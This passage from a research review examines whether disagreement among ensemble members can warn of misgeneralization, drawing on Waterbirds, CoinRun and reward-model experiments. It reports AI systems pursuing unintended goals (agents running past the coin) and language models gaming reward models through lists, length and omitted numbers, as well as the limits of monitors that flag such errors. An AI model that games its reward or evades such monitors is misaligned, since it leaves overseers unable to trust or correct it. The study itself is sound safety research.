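Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Ensemble members seem to disagree on the images that a larger model would handle better. If so, their disagreement does not reveal mistakes that a larger model would also make.

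The evidence about cheap ensembles is thinner than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction extends the results to Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and a method that trains several subnetworks inside one network. Abe and colleagues tested such methods for accuracy, loss and calibration, and found that they performed no better on shifted images than their performance on familiar ones would predict. But they didn't repeat the comparison of disagreement at equal uncertainty for these methods, so it is only an inference that the methods' disagreement would behave the same way.

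### Visible and invisible error in larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply most directly to the pessimists. They accept that ensembles miss errors their members share, but find that those errors shrink faster than disagreement does as language models grow.

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, E. Whatever a real model loses beyond that is avoidable in principle, and it splits in two:

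average member loss − E = spread + (pooled loss − E).

Disagreement can't reveal errors that all the members of an ensemble share, including everything they are too small to learn. Suppose the next character in a text is the last digit of a long sum, and no member can add. Each member gives all ten digits the same probability, so disagreement is zero. The usual split of entropy would classify the uncertainty as noise, although a better model could predict the digit. A monitor could still use the members' own entropy, which is high here. But if the members were all confident of the same wrong digit, neither disagreement nor entropy would reveal the error.

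Both parts fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N. Across model families, spread fell as N to the power −0.08 to −0.20 and the invisible part as N to the power −0.17 to −0.33, with the invisible part falling faster in every family. For models trained from separate seeds on a text collection called Dolma, the exponents were −0.152 and −0.256. At those rates, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces spread by 30% and the invisible part by 45%. The share of its members' avoidable loss that an ensemble could detect would then rise, for example, from 20% to about 24%.

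The visible share depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. With some plausible values of E, the share grows only slightly. In the comparison with a larger reference model, which doesn't require E, the visible share also generally rose with size. However, that comparison doesn't count mistakes that the reference model shares with the ensemble.

The reply also applies to the claim that one larger model can replace an ensemble. If spread keeps shrinking more slowly than the benefit of extra size, then beyond some scale two models will predict better than one model with twice the parameters. In most comparisons the single larger model still predicted better, although ensembles overtook it on some specialised text, such as chess games or musical notation. Such text is visibly unusual, the other measurements come from ordinary web pages, and none involves the kind of novelty that matters for safety.

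Even a slow decline in disagreement causes problems. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this decline epistemic uncertainty collapse. He took 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and pooled them into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, each group's predictions came closer to the average of all possible training runs, so the groups disagreed less. Their disagreement on photographs of house numbers collapsed, and disagreement became somewhat worse at separating those photographs from familiar ones.

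Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally by averaging many partial models. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits. Making the networks wider reduced their disagreement on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, while accuracy stayed about the same. He then used masks to extract ten different subnetworks from one wide network, and these recovered much of the lost disagreement. He notes that other explanations are possible, and he tested no language models.

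In that experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, even though they disagreed less on both. Ranking inputs by disagreement can therefore still work when the disagreement is much smaller. But a team that sets a fixed alarm threshold on small models and keeps it for larger ones may find that the alarm hardly ever goes off.

Two of these findings seem to conflict. Goel and colleagues report that more capable models make more similar mistakes, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement exposes a growing share of avoidable loss. They may both be right, because the first study compares different developers' models on exam questions and the second compares models within a family on next-token prediction. Instruction tuning may also matter. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger trend in instruction-tuned models, while the scaling results come mostly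 from models that were only pretrained. If tuning makes models' errors more similar, the scaling laws overstate how much avoidable loss disagreement exposes in the assistants and agents people use. Nobody has yet measured both quantities on the same models before and after tuning.

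## The view that members must be trained to disagree

The proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error assumes that the ensemble's members are fixed. Supporters of a fourth view want to train the members to differ by rewarding them for fitting the same labels with different rules.

### Why more seeds may find the same shortcut

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain inserted to treat it. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting the drain, but then miss the disease in untreated patients. Detecting the drain and detecting the collapsed lung both fit the labels, and training tends to produce the rule that uses the simpler or more conspicuous feature, a tendency called simplicity bias. Changing the random seed doesn't remove this bias, so five models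 trained with different seeds may all rely on the drain and agree on every untreated patient.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds against land or water. In their harder version, every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird on land, so a network could classify them all correctly from the background alone. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where the network does worst. An ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8%. Using a few extra labels to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither had learned to classify by the bird. Two members trained to disagree reached 82.4% after the same kind of selection. The ordinary members probably started from the same pretrained weights, as is usual for this benchmark, and might have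 differed more if they had been pretrained separately.

### Independence and opposition

The methods in this family all use a labelled set and an unlabelled set. The unlabelled inputs come from the new situation, where rules that fit the labels may give different answers. For two members, training minimizes

loss of member 1 on the labels + loss of member 2 on the labels + α × (their agreement on the unlabelled inputs),

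where α sets how much disagreement counts. The methods differ mainly in how they define agreement.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, aims for statistical independence. Let P(a, b) be the share of unlabelled inputs to which member 1 gives answer a and member 2 gives answer b. DivDis penalises

I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which is zero when one member's answer carries no information about the other's. This is also a mutual information, but it measures how closely two members' answers go together, so a low value means more disagreement. Lee and colleagues chose independence over opposition because a member that always gives the opposite of another's answer still uses the same feature. An optional extra term keeps each member's overall mix of answers close to an expected one. Without it, a member could satisfy the penalty by answering "waterbird" to every new picture.

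D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, pushes for as much disagreement as possible. It trains the first member normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while minimizing

−ln [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

on the unlabelled inputs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities for "waterbird". The bracket is the chance that the members give different answers if each answers at random according to its own probabilities. When both assign 0.99, the penalty is 3.92. When one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.02. The members are separate networks, and Pagliardini and colleagues train them one after another because joint training was unstable.

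They also prove that the method works in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, and the first member has learned to use only colour. If the unlabelled data contain colours and shapes in new combinations, the best second member uses only shape.

### ACE and the mix rate

Two sensible rules usually agree on many new inputs. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background both classify a duck on a lake as a waterbird, so there is no reason to force them to disagree about it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that rewards confident disagreement only on inputs where the members already differ most.

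ACE depends on the mix rate, the share of new inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. If C₁ and C₂ are the two rules, the mix rate is

r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x)).

The true rate is normally unknown, so the user assumes a lower bound, r̄. With N unlabelled inputs, training then repeats three steps:

1. For each input, compute the probability of a split in each direction. This is p₁(1 − p₂) for "member 1 yes, member 2 no", and (1 − p₁)p₂ for the reverse.
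2. Select the k = r̄N/2 inputs with the highest probability in each direction. Call these sets T₁₀ and T₀₁.
3. Train both members towards a confident split on the selected inputs, and ignore the other unlabelled inputs.

The loss on the unlabelled data is

L = (1/k) Σ [−ln p₁(x) − ln(1 − p₂(x))] over x in T₁₀
  + (1/k) Σ [−ln(1 − p₁(x)) − ln p₂(x)] over x in T₀₁.

The loss is small when member 1 is sure of "yes" and member 2 is sure of "no" on the first set, and the other way round on the second. Training also includes the usual loss on the labelled data, so both members must still fit the labels. The software repeats the selection for each small batch of data and raises the bound gradually from zero. If one direction of disagreement is much rarer than the other, the software can pool the two and take the highest probabilities overall.

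Suppose a team has 1,000 unlabelled bird pictures and sets r̄ to 0.1. ACE then selects 50 pictures in each direction. The table gives made-up probabilities of "waterbird" early in training.

| Picture | Member 1 | Member 2 | Chance of yes/no | Chance of no/yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Duck in a wood | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Sparrow over a lake | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

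The duck on the lake is unlikely to be among the selected pictures, so the members can keep agreeing about it. The duck in the wood probably enters the yes/no set, where its loss is −ln 0.55 − ln 0.65 = 1.03. Moving the members to 0.95 and 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.10. The sparrow enters the other set and pushes each member the opposite way from the duck. Member 1 is learning to judge by the bird and member 2 by the background. A slightly different start could have reversed these roles, and the loss doesn't identify which rule people intended.

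D-BAT would also penalise the members for agreeing about the duck on the lake, with a penalty of 3.02. DivDis has a similar problem when mismatches are rare. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 10% of the pictures are mismatched, a perfect bird detector and a perfect background detector have a mutual information of 0.37, so DivDis penalises the pair of rules it should find. In this balanced case, DivDis's penalty on this pair is zero only if half the pictures are mismatched, and D-BAT's is zero only if all of them are. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE doesn't penalise the right pair as long as the assumed rate of each kind of mismatch is no higher than the true rate. This guarantee is weak because other pairs can also reach zero loss.

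### Results on birds and backgrounds

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on the original Waterbirds, where some labelled pictures break the link between bird and background. The figures below apply only if someone has already identified which member classifies by the bird. ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5 are versions of ACE with assumed mix rates of 0.1 and 0.5.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
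|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 60.2% | 68.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 53.9% | 88.9% | 74.0% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| ACE 0.5 | 70.9% | 92.8% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 8.1 points for DivDis). The background column matters more for a warning system, because an alarm needs one member that follows the right rule and one that follows the wrong rule. If each member's errors were unrelated to the other's and equally common in all four groups, the two ACE 0.5 members would disagree on about 85% of mismatched pictures and 15% of matched ones, and the two DivDis members on about 69% and 31%. These estimates are rough because errors are more common in some groups. The experiment also measured only accuracy, and did not test how well disagreement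 works as an alarm.

D-BAT's poor score may reflect tuning. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported that D-BAT averaged 88.7% accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues appear to have weighted the disagreement penalty at 0.15, though they note that Pagliardini and colleagues found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. D-BAT also depends on its first member following a clear rule. When Daniels and colleagues trained one member on background labels, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%.

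These pictures are closer to safety-relevant novelty than to surface shift, because a duck and a forest are each familiar but a different rule now gives the right answer.

### Useful disagreement from one network

The members in DivDis and ACE can be two heads on one shared network. A DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one. The extra heads add little to either.

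In the harder Waterbirds test, two heads on one network did far better than an ordinary ensemble, which weakens the case for training members independently. Sharing weights removes differences that arise by chance, but DivDis and ACE train their heads to disagree. An ensemble that shares weights may therefore disagree less on average than an independently trained one and still disagree more on the inputs that matter.

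In DivDis, the disagreement term also trains the shared layers, so they can learn the shape of a bird even if they would not have learned it in ordinary training. Freezing a large model and training only the heads saves computation but removes this ability. Pagliardini and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method with a fixed encoder, since no member can use a feature that the encoder has already discarded.

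Pagliardini and colleagues compared how well D-BAT, independently trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout recognise unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of four on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on photographs from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensemble and dropout both gave many of these photographs a probability above 0.9 for some familiar class, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on familiar classes was 91.2%, close to the ordinary ensemble's 92%. But D-BAT alone had the advantage of training on unlabelled pictures from the other five CIFAR-10 classes. The test also used new classes of object, which are a visible kind of novelty.

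### Unlabelled examples of the new situation

The main practical objection is that these methods need inputs for which the rules predict different labels, before anyone knows what the rules are. Pagliardini and colleagues measured what happens when the unlabelled inputs only roughly meet this requirement. Two of their tasks join a handwritten digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. Both predict the label during training, but only the picture does in the test. The third task, finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, involves a surface shift.

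| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Related unlabelled data helped in all three tasks. For the digits and vehicles, though, most of the benefit disappeared when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Perturbed copies of training inputs can also serve as unlabelled data, as they did in Pagliardini and colleagues' toy example.

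### Sensitivity to the mix rate

Even the right kind of unlabelled data can contain the wrong proportion of mismatches. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this proportion for the digits and vehicles. As the theory predicts, D-BAT did best when every unlabelled picture was mismatched, and DivDis did best when half were. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

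ACE still depends on the assumption, but makes it explicit. Across six datasets, Daniels and colleagues found that ACE 0.1 was the best method when the true mix rate was 0.1, and got worse as the rate rose. ACE 0.5 was best at rates of 0.5 or more and did poorly at lower ones. To estimate the rate without labels, they suggest running ACE with many assumed rates and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they had used the right answers to choose the threshold for a noticeable increase.

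Rare dangers make the problem much harder, although none of these experiments tested them. Suppose a harmful rule and the intended one differ on one record in 10,000. A collection of 100,000 unlabelled records would contain ten such cases, but an assumed rate of 0.1 would make the members disagree on about 10,000 records. Setting the rate correctly would not help much, because ACE selects records within each batch. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled images, and fewer than 1% of batches that size would contain any of the ten cases. A team would first have to collect records in which the dangerous situation is common, which requires some idea of what that situation is.

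### Disagreement about the wrong things

Members can satisfy a disagreement objective without learning any rule that people care about. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's members may disagree over unrelated features as long as they still fit the labelled data. In the bird example, they might disagree about pictures taken at dusk.

Pagliardini and colleagues describe a worse failure, which can occur when labelled and unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart. The second member can learn to recognise the unlabelled inputs and reverse its answer on them. It then fits every label and disagrees with the first member whenever an input looks new. Such an ensemble would be sensitive to surface shift but useless for detecting misgeneralization.

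A disagreement objective narrows down the possible second rules, but which one the network learns still depends on the network's own bias. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining, instead of the best, lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make either of two architectures learn the intended rule while the other did no better than guessing.

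Adding members may not solve the problem. In a toy problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained twenty heads that together covered the straight boundaries consistent with the labels. On harder tasks, however, Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two members. ACE also gets more complicated with more members, since five members can split in 30 ways on a yes-or-no question, while two can split in only two. If the dangerous rule is the tenth simplest, there is little reason to expect that any member trained with present methods will learn it.

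### A general penalty on agreement

With language models, it is also less obvious where ensemble members should disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding disagreement on ordinary text. They branched a small model from its parent after 62.5% of training. Branching that late normally loses most of the spread. The parent continued training as usual, while the branch minimized its prediction loss minus twice its spread from the parent, measured on the training text.

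The table gives the results for a model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte.

| Pair of models | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary branch and parent | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Branch rewarded for disagreement, and parent | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independently trained | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The reward for disagreement increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 across four model sizes of up to 51 million parameters, but mostly by making the branch a worse model. Higher member losses offset 93% to 106% of the increase. Independently trained pairs still had more spread and lower pooled losses at every size.

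This result is stronger evidence against general diversity penalties than against DivDis or ACE. In ordinary text, the next byte acts as a label, so a model that moves away from a good prediction usually increases its loss. On an unlabelled picture of a duck in a wood, a model can follow a second rule without increasing its loss on the labels. The experiment does show that a team can't tell from spread alone whether it has gained a new rule or just a weaker member.

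*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that losses rewarding differences between models didn't appear to help language models, despite many variations. Concentrating on difficult examples either led to the same solutions as random seeds or picked up spurious correlations. The paper suggests that these methods lack a way to isolate structured subsets of the data on which different solutions exist. A team building a classifier on a language model can choose the unlabelled set itself, and Daniels and colleagues have tried this for detecting tampered measurements.

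### Choosing among members with a few labels

Disagreement can show that at least two rules fit the data, but a person still has to decide which is right. DivDis sorts the unlabelled inputs by how far its members' predictions differ, has a person label the top few and keeps the most accurate member. Labelling a picture of a duck on a lake wouldn't help to separate a rule based on the bird from one based on the background, but labelling a single duck in a wood can. On the harder versions of Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity photographs, DivDis with four labels from the new situation outperformed two retraining methods with 128. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent's goals in *CoinRun* by showing a person one image for each of two candidate goals and asking which was right.

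With many members, it may be better to adjust their weights than to pick one. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their method for this HyRe. If member k makes e_k mistakes on the labelled examples, its weight in the pooled prediction is

w_k = exp(−e_k) / Σ exp(−e_j),

where the sum runs over all members j. With two members that make zero and three mistakes on five examples, the better one gets 95% of the weight. With one perfect member among 100 and three mistakes from each of the others, it gets only 17%. By the time the others have made ten mistakes each, it gets more than 99%. A handful of labels can therefore decide between two rules, but finding one good member in a large ensemble takes more.

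HyRe's ensemble members need few extra parameters. In one experiment, 100 heads added 0.03% to the size of a 2-billion-parameter language model. Each member's output includes that of a fixed random network, which helps keep the members from becoming identical on new inputs without a loss that rewards disagreement. The heads predicted which of two answers people would prefer, on 27 test collections covering chat, safety and reasoning. For one model, the original scored 88.4% and an equally weighted ensemble scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads gave 86.5% with one labelled example per collection, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. Picking the best head for each collection with full knowledge of the answers would have given 93.1%, so the ensemble contained useful differences that ten labels only partly exploited.

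Reweighting also helped on tumour slides from a new hospital, but not on four other datasets with natural shifts. On the tumour slides, reweighting did better than retraining the model when there were four or eight labelled examples, but retraining eventually overtook it as the number of examples grew. All of these tests measured accuracy after someone had supplied labels, not whether disagreement would have warned anyone that labels were needed. Benoit and colleagues also point out that selection cannot help if no member has learned the intended rule.

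## Does disagreement reveal misgeneralization?

A warning of misgeneralization has to come while the system still behaves competently, before anyone knows that it has learned the wrong rule. Researchers have tested whether a single game-playing agent's uncertainty gives such a warning, but apparently nobody has published a test of an ensemble of these agents. The evidence from reward models, which score language models' answers, is better because some of those experiments compare shared with separate pretraining.

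### The coin at the right-hand wall

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past lava and monsters, and earns a reward only when it reaches the coin. In the default levels the coin is always at the right end, so an agent that tries to go right earns the same reward as one that tries to get the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested trained agents on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

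The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of this failure. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with a misplaced coin. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. The agent's behaviour was clearer evidence. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

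More varied training levels reduce misgeneralization. In the 2021 experiments, agents misgeneralized less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose. Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level even when the coin was scattered over only the last 20% of each training level. But a developer has to know which feature to vary, and an alarm is most useful when the developer doesn't know this.

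### When the agent asked for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's uncertainty could serve as that alarm. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with misplaced coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the next move.

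They tried five measures of uncertainty, all calculated from the agent's scores for its possible actions:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the raw score behind that probability
- the probability of the action it actually picked
- the raw score of the action it picked
- the entropy of the whole distribution.

The thresholds come from the agent's behaviour in training. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked for help whenever it was less sure than in 80% of its training steps.

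All five measures improved on playing without help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked for help after it had missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. Part of this pattern may only reflect where the agent spends its time, since it can spend hundreds of steps at the wall after missing the coin.

Asking the expert for help at random worked significantly better than using any of the five measures to decide when to ask, at the same number of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because random requests came earlier in the level, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

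Another discouraging sign is that a threshold set at a given percentile of the training steps produced requests in very nearly that percentage of steps on the changed levels. Moving the coin therefore seems to have left the agent's overall confidence about the same as in training, though this is an inference.

Measuring how unusual the scene was, instead of how uncertain the agent was, helped a little. Trinh and colleagues used an anomaly detector that learns the tightest sphere around the training observations and flags anything far outside it. When applied to the raw image, the detector barely improved on the five measures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. When applied to the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking for help at random, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of a misplaced coin.

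### Whether the agent's features contain the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies on the changed levels, which a real developer couldn't do, to find out how much better a request policy could be. One received the screen image and the other the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than every other method, including asking at random.

The policy that received the image requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's features requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. Its requests tended to come near ledges, where many of the coins were and where the expert's jumps were useful anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

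The evidence for this is indirect. The second policy already earned high rewards by asking near ledges, so it could gain little by learning to use a faint trace of the coin, even if the features contained one. Training a small classifier to read the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test. The conclusion is still plausible, because in training the coin gave the agent no information that the wall didn't also give.

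### What this implies for an ensemble of agents

Trinh and colleagues did not test any ensembles, so the claims about ensembles below are inferred. If the agent's features don't represent the coin, ensemble members that share those features may still disagree about a scene, but moving the coin won't change how much they disagree. This holds for any number of heads, for dropout confined to the last layer, and even for heads trained to disagree, as long as the features stay frozen.

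Other low-compute methods can change the features, since adapters alter the layers below the output and snapshots come from a network that is still learning. But if the coin is at the wall in every training level, the reward doesn't train any member to represent the coin separately from the wall, so any differences between members would have to arise by chance.

Independently trained agents could each learn their own features, but they may not disagree about the goal. Several teams have trained CoinRun agents separately, and the agents kept learning to run to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this goal is easier to learn. In terms of the earlier argument, inductive bias seems to determine which goal agents learn in CoinRun, with the seed mattering little. Five such agents would probably all run past the coin. They might still choose different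 moves at a ledge, which could set off a false alarm.

The missing experiment is to train five agents from different seeds, make dropout, snapshot and adapter variants of one of them, and compare how much the agents in each group disagree when a misplaced coin comes into view. The comparison should use actions taken before the agent passes the coin, because Trinh and colleagues showed that averaging over the whole level can be misleading.

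The closest published result comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who used ACE to train two reward hypotheses to disagree with each other. Their agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced one hypothesis that rewarded reaching the wall and another that rewarded reaching the coin.

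| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person picked | 71.7% |

The hypotheses took images of the game as input, so they could use the coin even if the original agent's features had discarded it. This result is encouraging for ensemble members trained to disagree, but the method required scenes from the changed levels, and the experiment measured coins collected rather than warnings. The chosen agent also practised on the changed levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate as the reward.

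### Reward models as a test of misgeneralization

Reward models offer a test with real ensembles. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Training a language model towards high scores of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

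A reward model can misgeneralize in the same way as a CoinRun agent. If the summaries people prefer tend to be slightly longer, "prefer the better summary" and "prefer the longer summary" fit many of the same comparisons. Once a language model trains on the scores, it starts writing summaries much longer than any in the data, and the two rules give different answers. This also partly resembles the case of adversarial inputs, because an optimizer pushes the system towards inputs on which the rules differ.

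The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so ensemble members' scores can differ by a constant, which is harmless but inflates disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on (r_A + r_B)², which pulls the sum of each pair of scores towards zero.

### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from five different seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and which text was sampled from a shared collection, so each seed gave a model pretrained on different text. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. This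 gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

On familiar comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. The next table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how far the score dropped when a second reward model scored the answer that the first had rated highest among 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

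| Task and model size | Drop with the same pretraining | Drop with separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The drop shows how much of the winner's score was specific to the model that chose it. It was only 27% to 59% as large with a second fine-tuning of the same pretrained model as with a separately pretrained model. This is the clearest evidence so far that shared pretraining hides errors relevant to safety as well as average disagreement on ordinary text.

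The share rose with model size in both tasks, much as it did for late branches in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' small text models. But 3 billion parameters is far fewer than today's leading models have.

Disagreement also grew as a language model trained on reward models' scores. When Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries at intervals during RLHF, pairs of reward models ranked the later summaries less similarly. This was especially true when the language model could move far from its starting point and when the reward models had been pretrained separately. So disagreement does respond to at least part of this kind of misgeneralization.

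### How much the ensembles helped

The researchers next built ensembles of five, averaged the members' scores and used the average to pick the best summary or reply. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model rated the chosen answer above one from the original language model.

| Task and model size | Single reward model | Five fine-tunings, shared pretraining | Five separate pretrainings |
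|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Separate pretraining was best in every row. The fine-tuning ensembles got about 40% of its benefit on summaries and between 50% and 70% on assistant replies, without requiring four extra pretraining runs. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. When a different language model judged the largest models' choices, separate pretraining was still significantly better on summaries, but the difference on assistant replies was not significant.

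Separate pretraining mattered more in RLHF, which optimizes more strongly against the reward model. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the usual penalty on moving away from the original language model, from 0.05 to 0.025. The average score the judge gave then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for the ensemble with separate pretraining.

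Averaging scores cancels individual errors without measuring disagreement, so these gains don't show that disagreement flagged errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores, which penalizes answers the members disagree about. For ensembles with separate pretraining, this raised the success rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1% at the smallest size, but lowered it slightly in the other five rows. Penalizing disagreement seems to have added little to averaging.

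### Lists, length and missing numbers

Even pretraining the ensemble members separately did not prevent some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used RLHF to train language models against a 770-million-parameter reward model ensemble of this kind, and against each of its members. They found five habits in the models' writing that the ensemble did not prevent.

On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of online posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original. When the reward was for faithfulness to the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this left fewer claims that could be wrong.

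The habits probably have different origins. The summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so every reward model could have learned those preferences from the shared labels and exaggerated them. Adding more pretraining runs would not change the labels. But the comparisons showed no preference for lists, so the models' preference for them must come from something else the ensemble members shared, such as their architecture, the text collection or some quality that correlated with lists in the data.

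The evidence on lists is also less uniform than the paper's summary of it. The share of lists reached about half for language models trained with the ensemble and with three of its members, but it was lower for the other two. The members may have disagreed somewhat about lists and had their disagreement overridden by the average. The paper infers agreement mainly from what the trained language models wrote, and doesn't report how far the members' scores differed on list-formatted answers. Measuring that difference would show whether a disagreement-based alarm would have stayed off.

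Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that RLHF moves answers far from it, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They say Monte Carlo dropout may fail the same way, though they didn't test it. If they are right, ensemble approximations would not do better, because dropout variants agree more than separately pretrained models do.

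### A more favourable result with artificial preferences

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, came to a more optimistic conclusion with ensemble members that shared pretraining. They fine-tuned one pretrained model five times, changing only the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. A larger reward model (7 billion parameters), rather than people, labelled the training comparisons and later judged the results. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

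They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. An invented example shows how these behave when the variance is multiplied by 0.5, the value they used when picking the best answer.

| Five members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decent answer: 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
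| A bad answer that fools three members: 10, 10, 10, 2, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | −0.88 |
| A bad answer that fools all five: 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average picks the second answer over the first, and the two cautious rules don't. All three rules pick the third answer over both.

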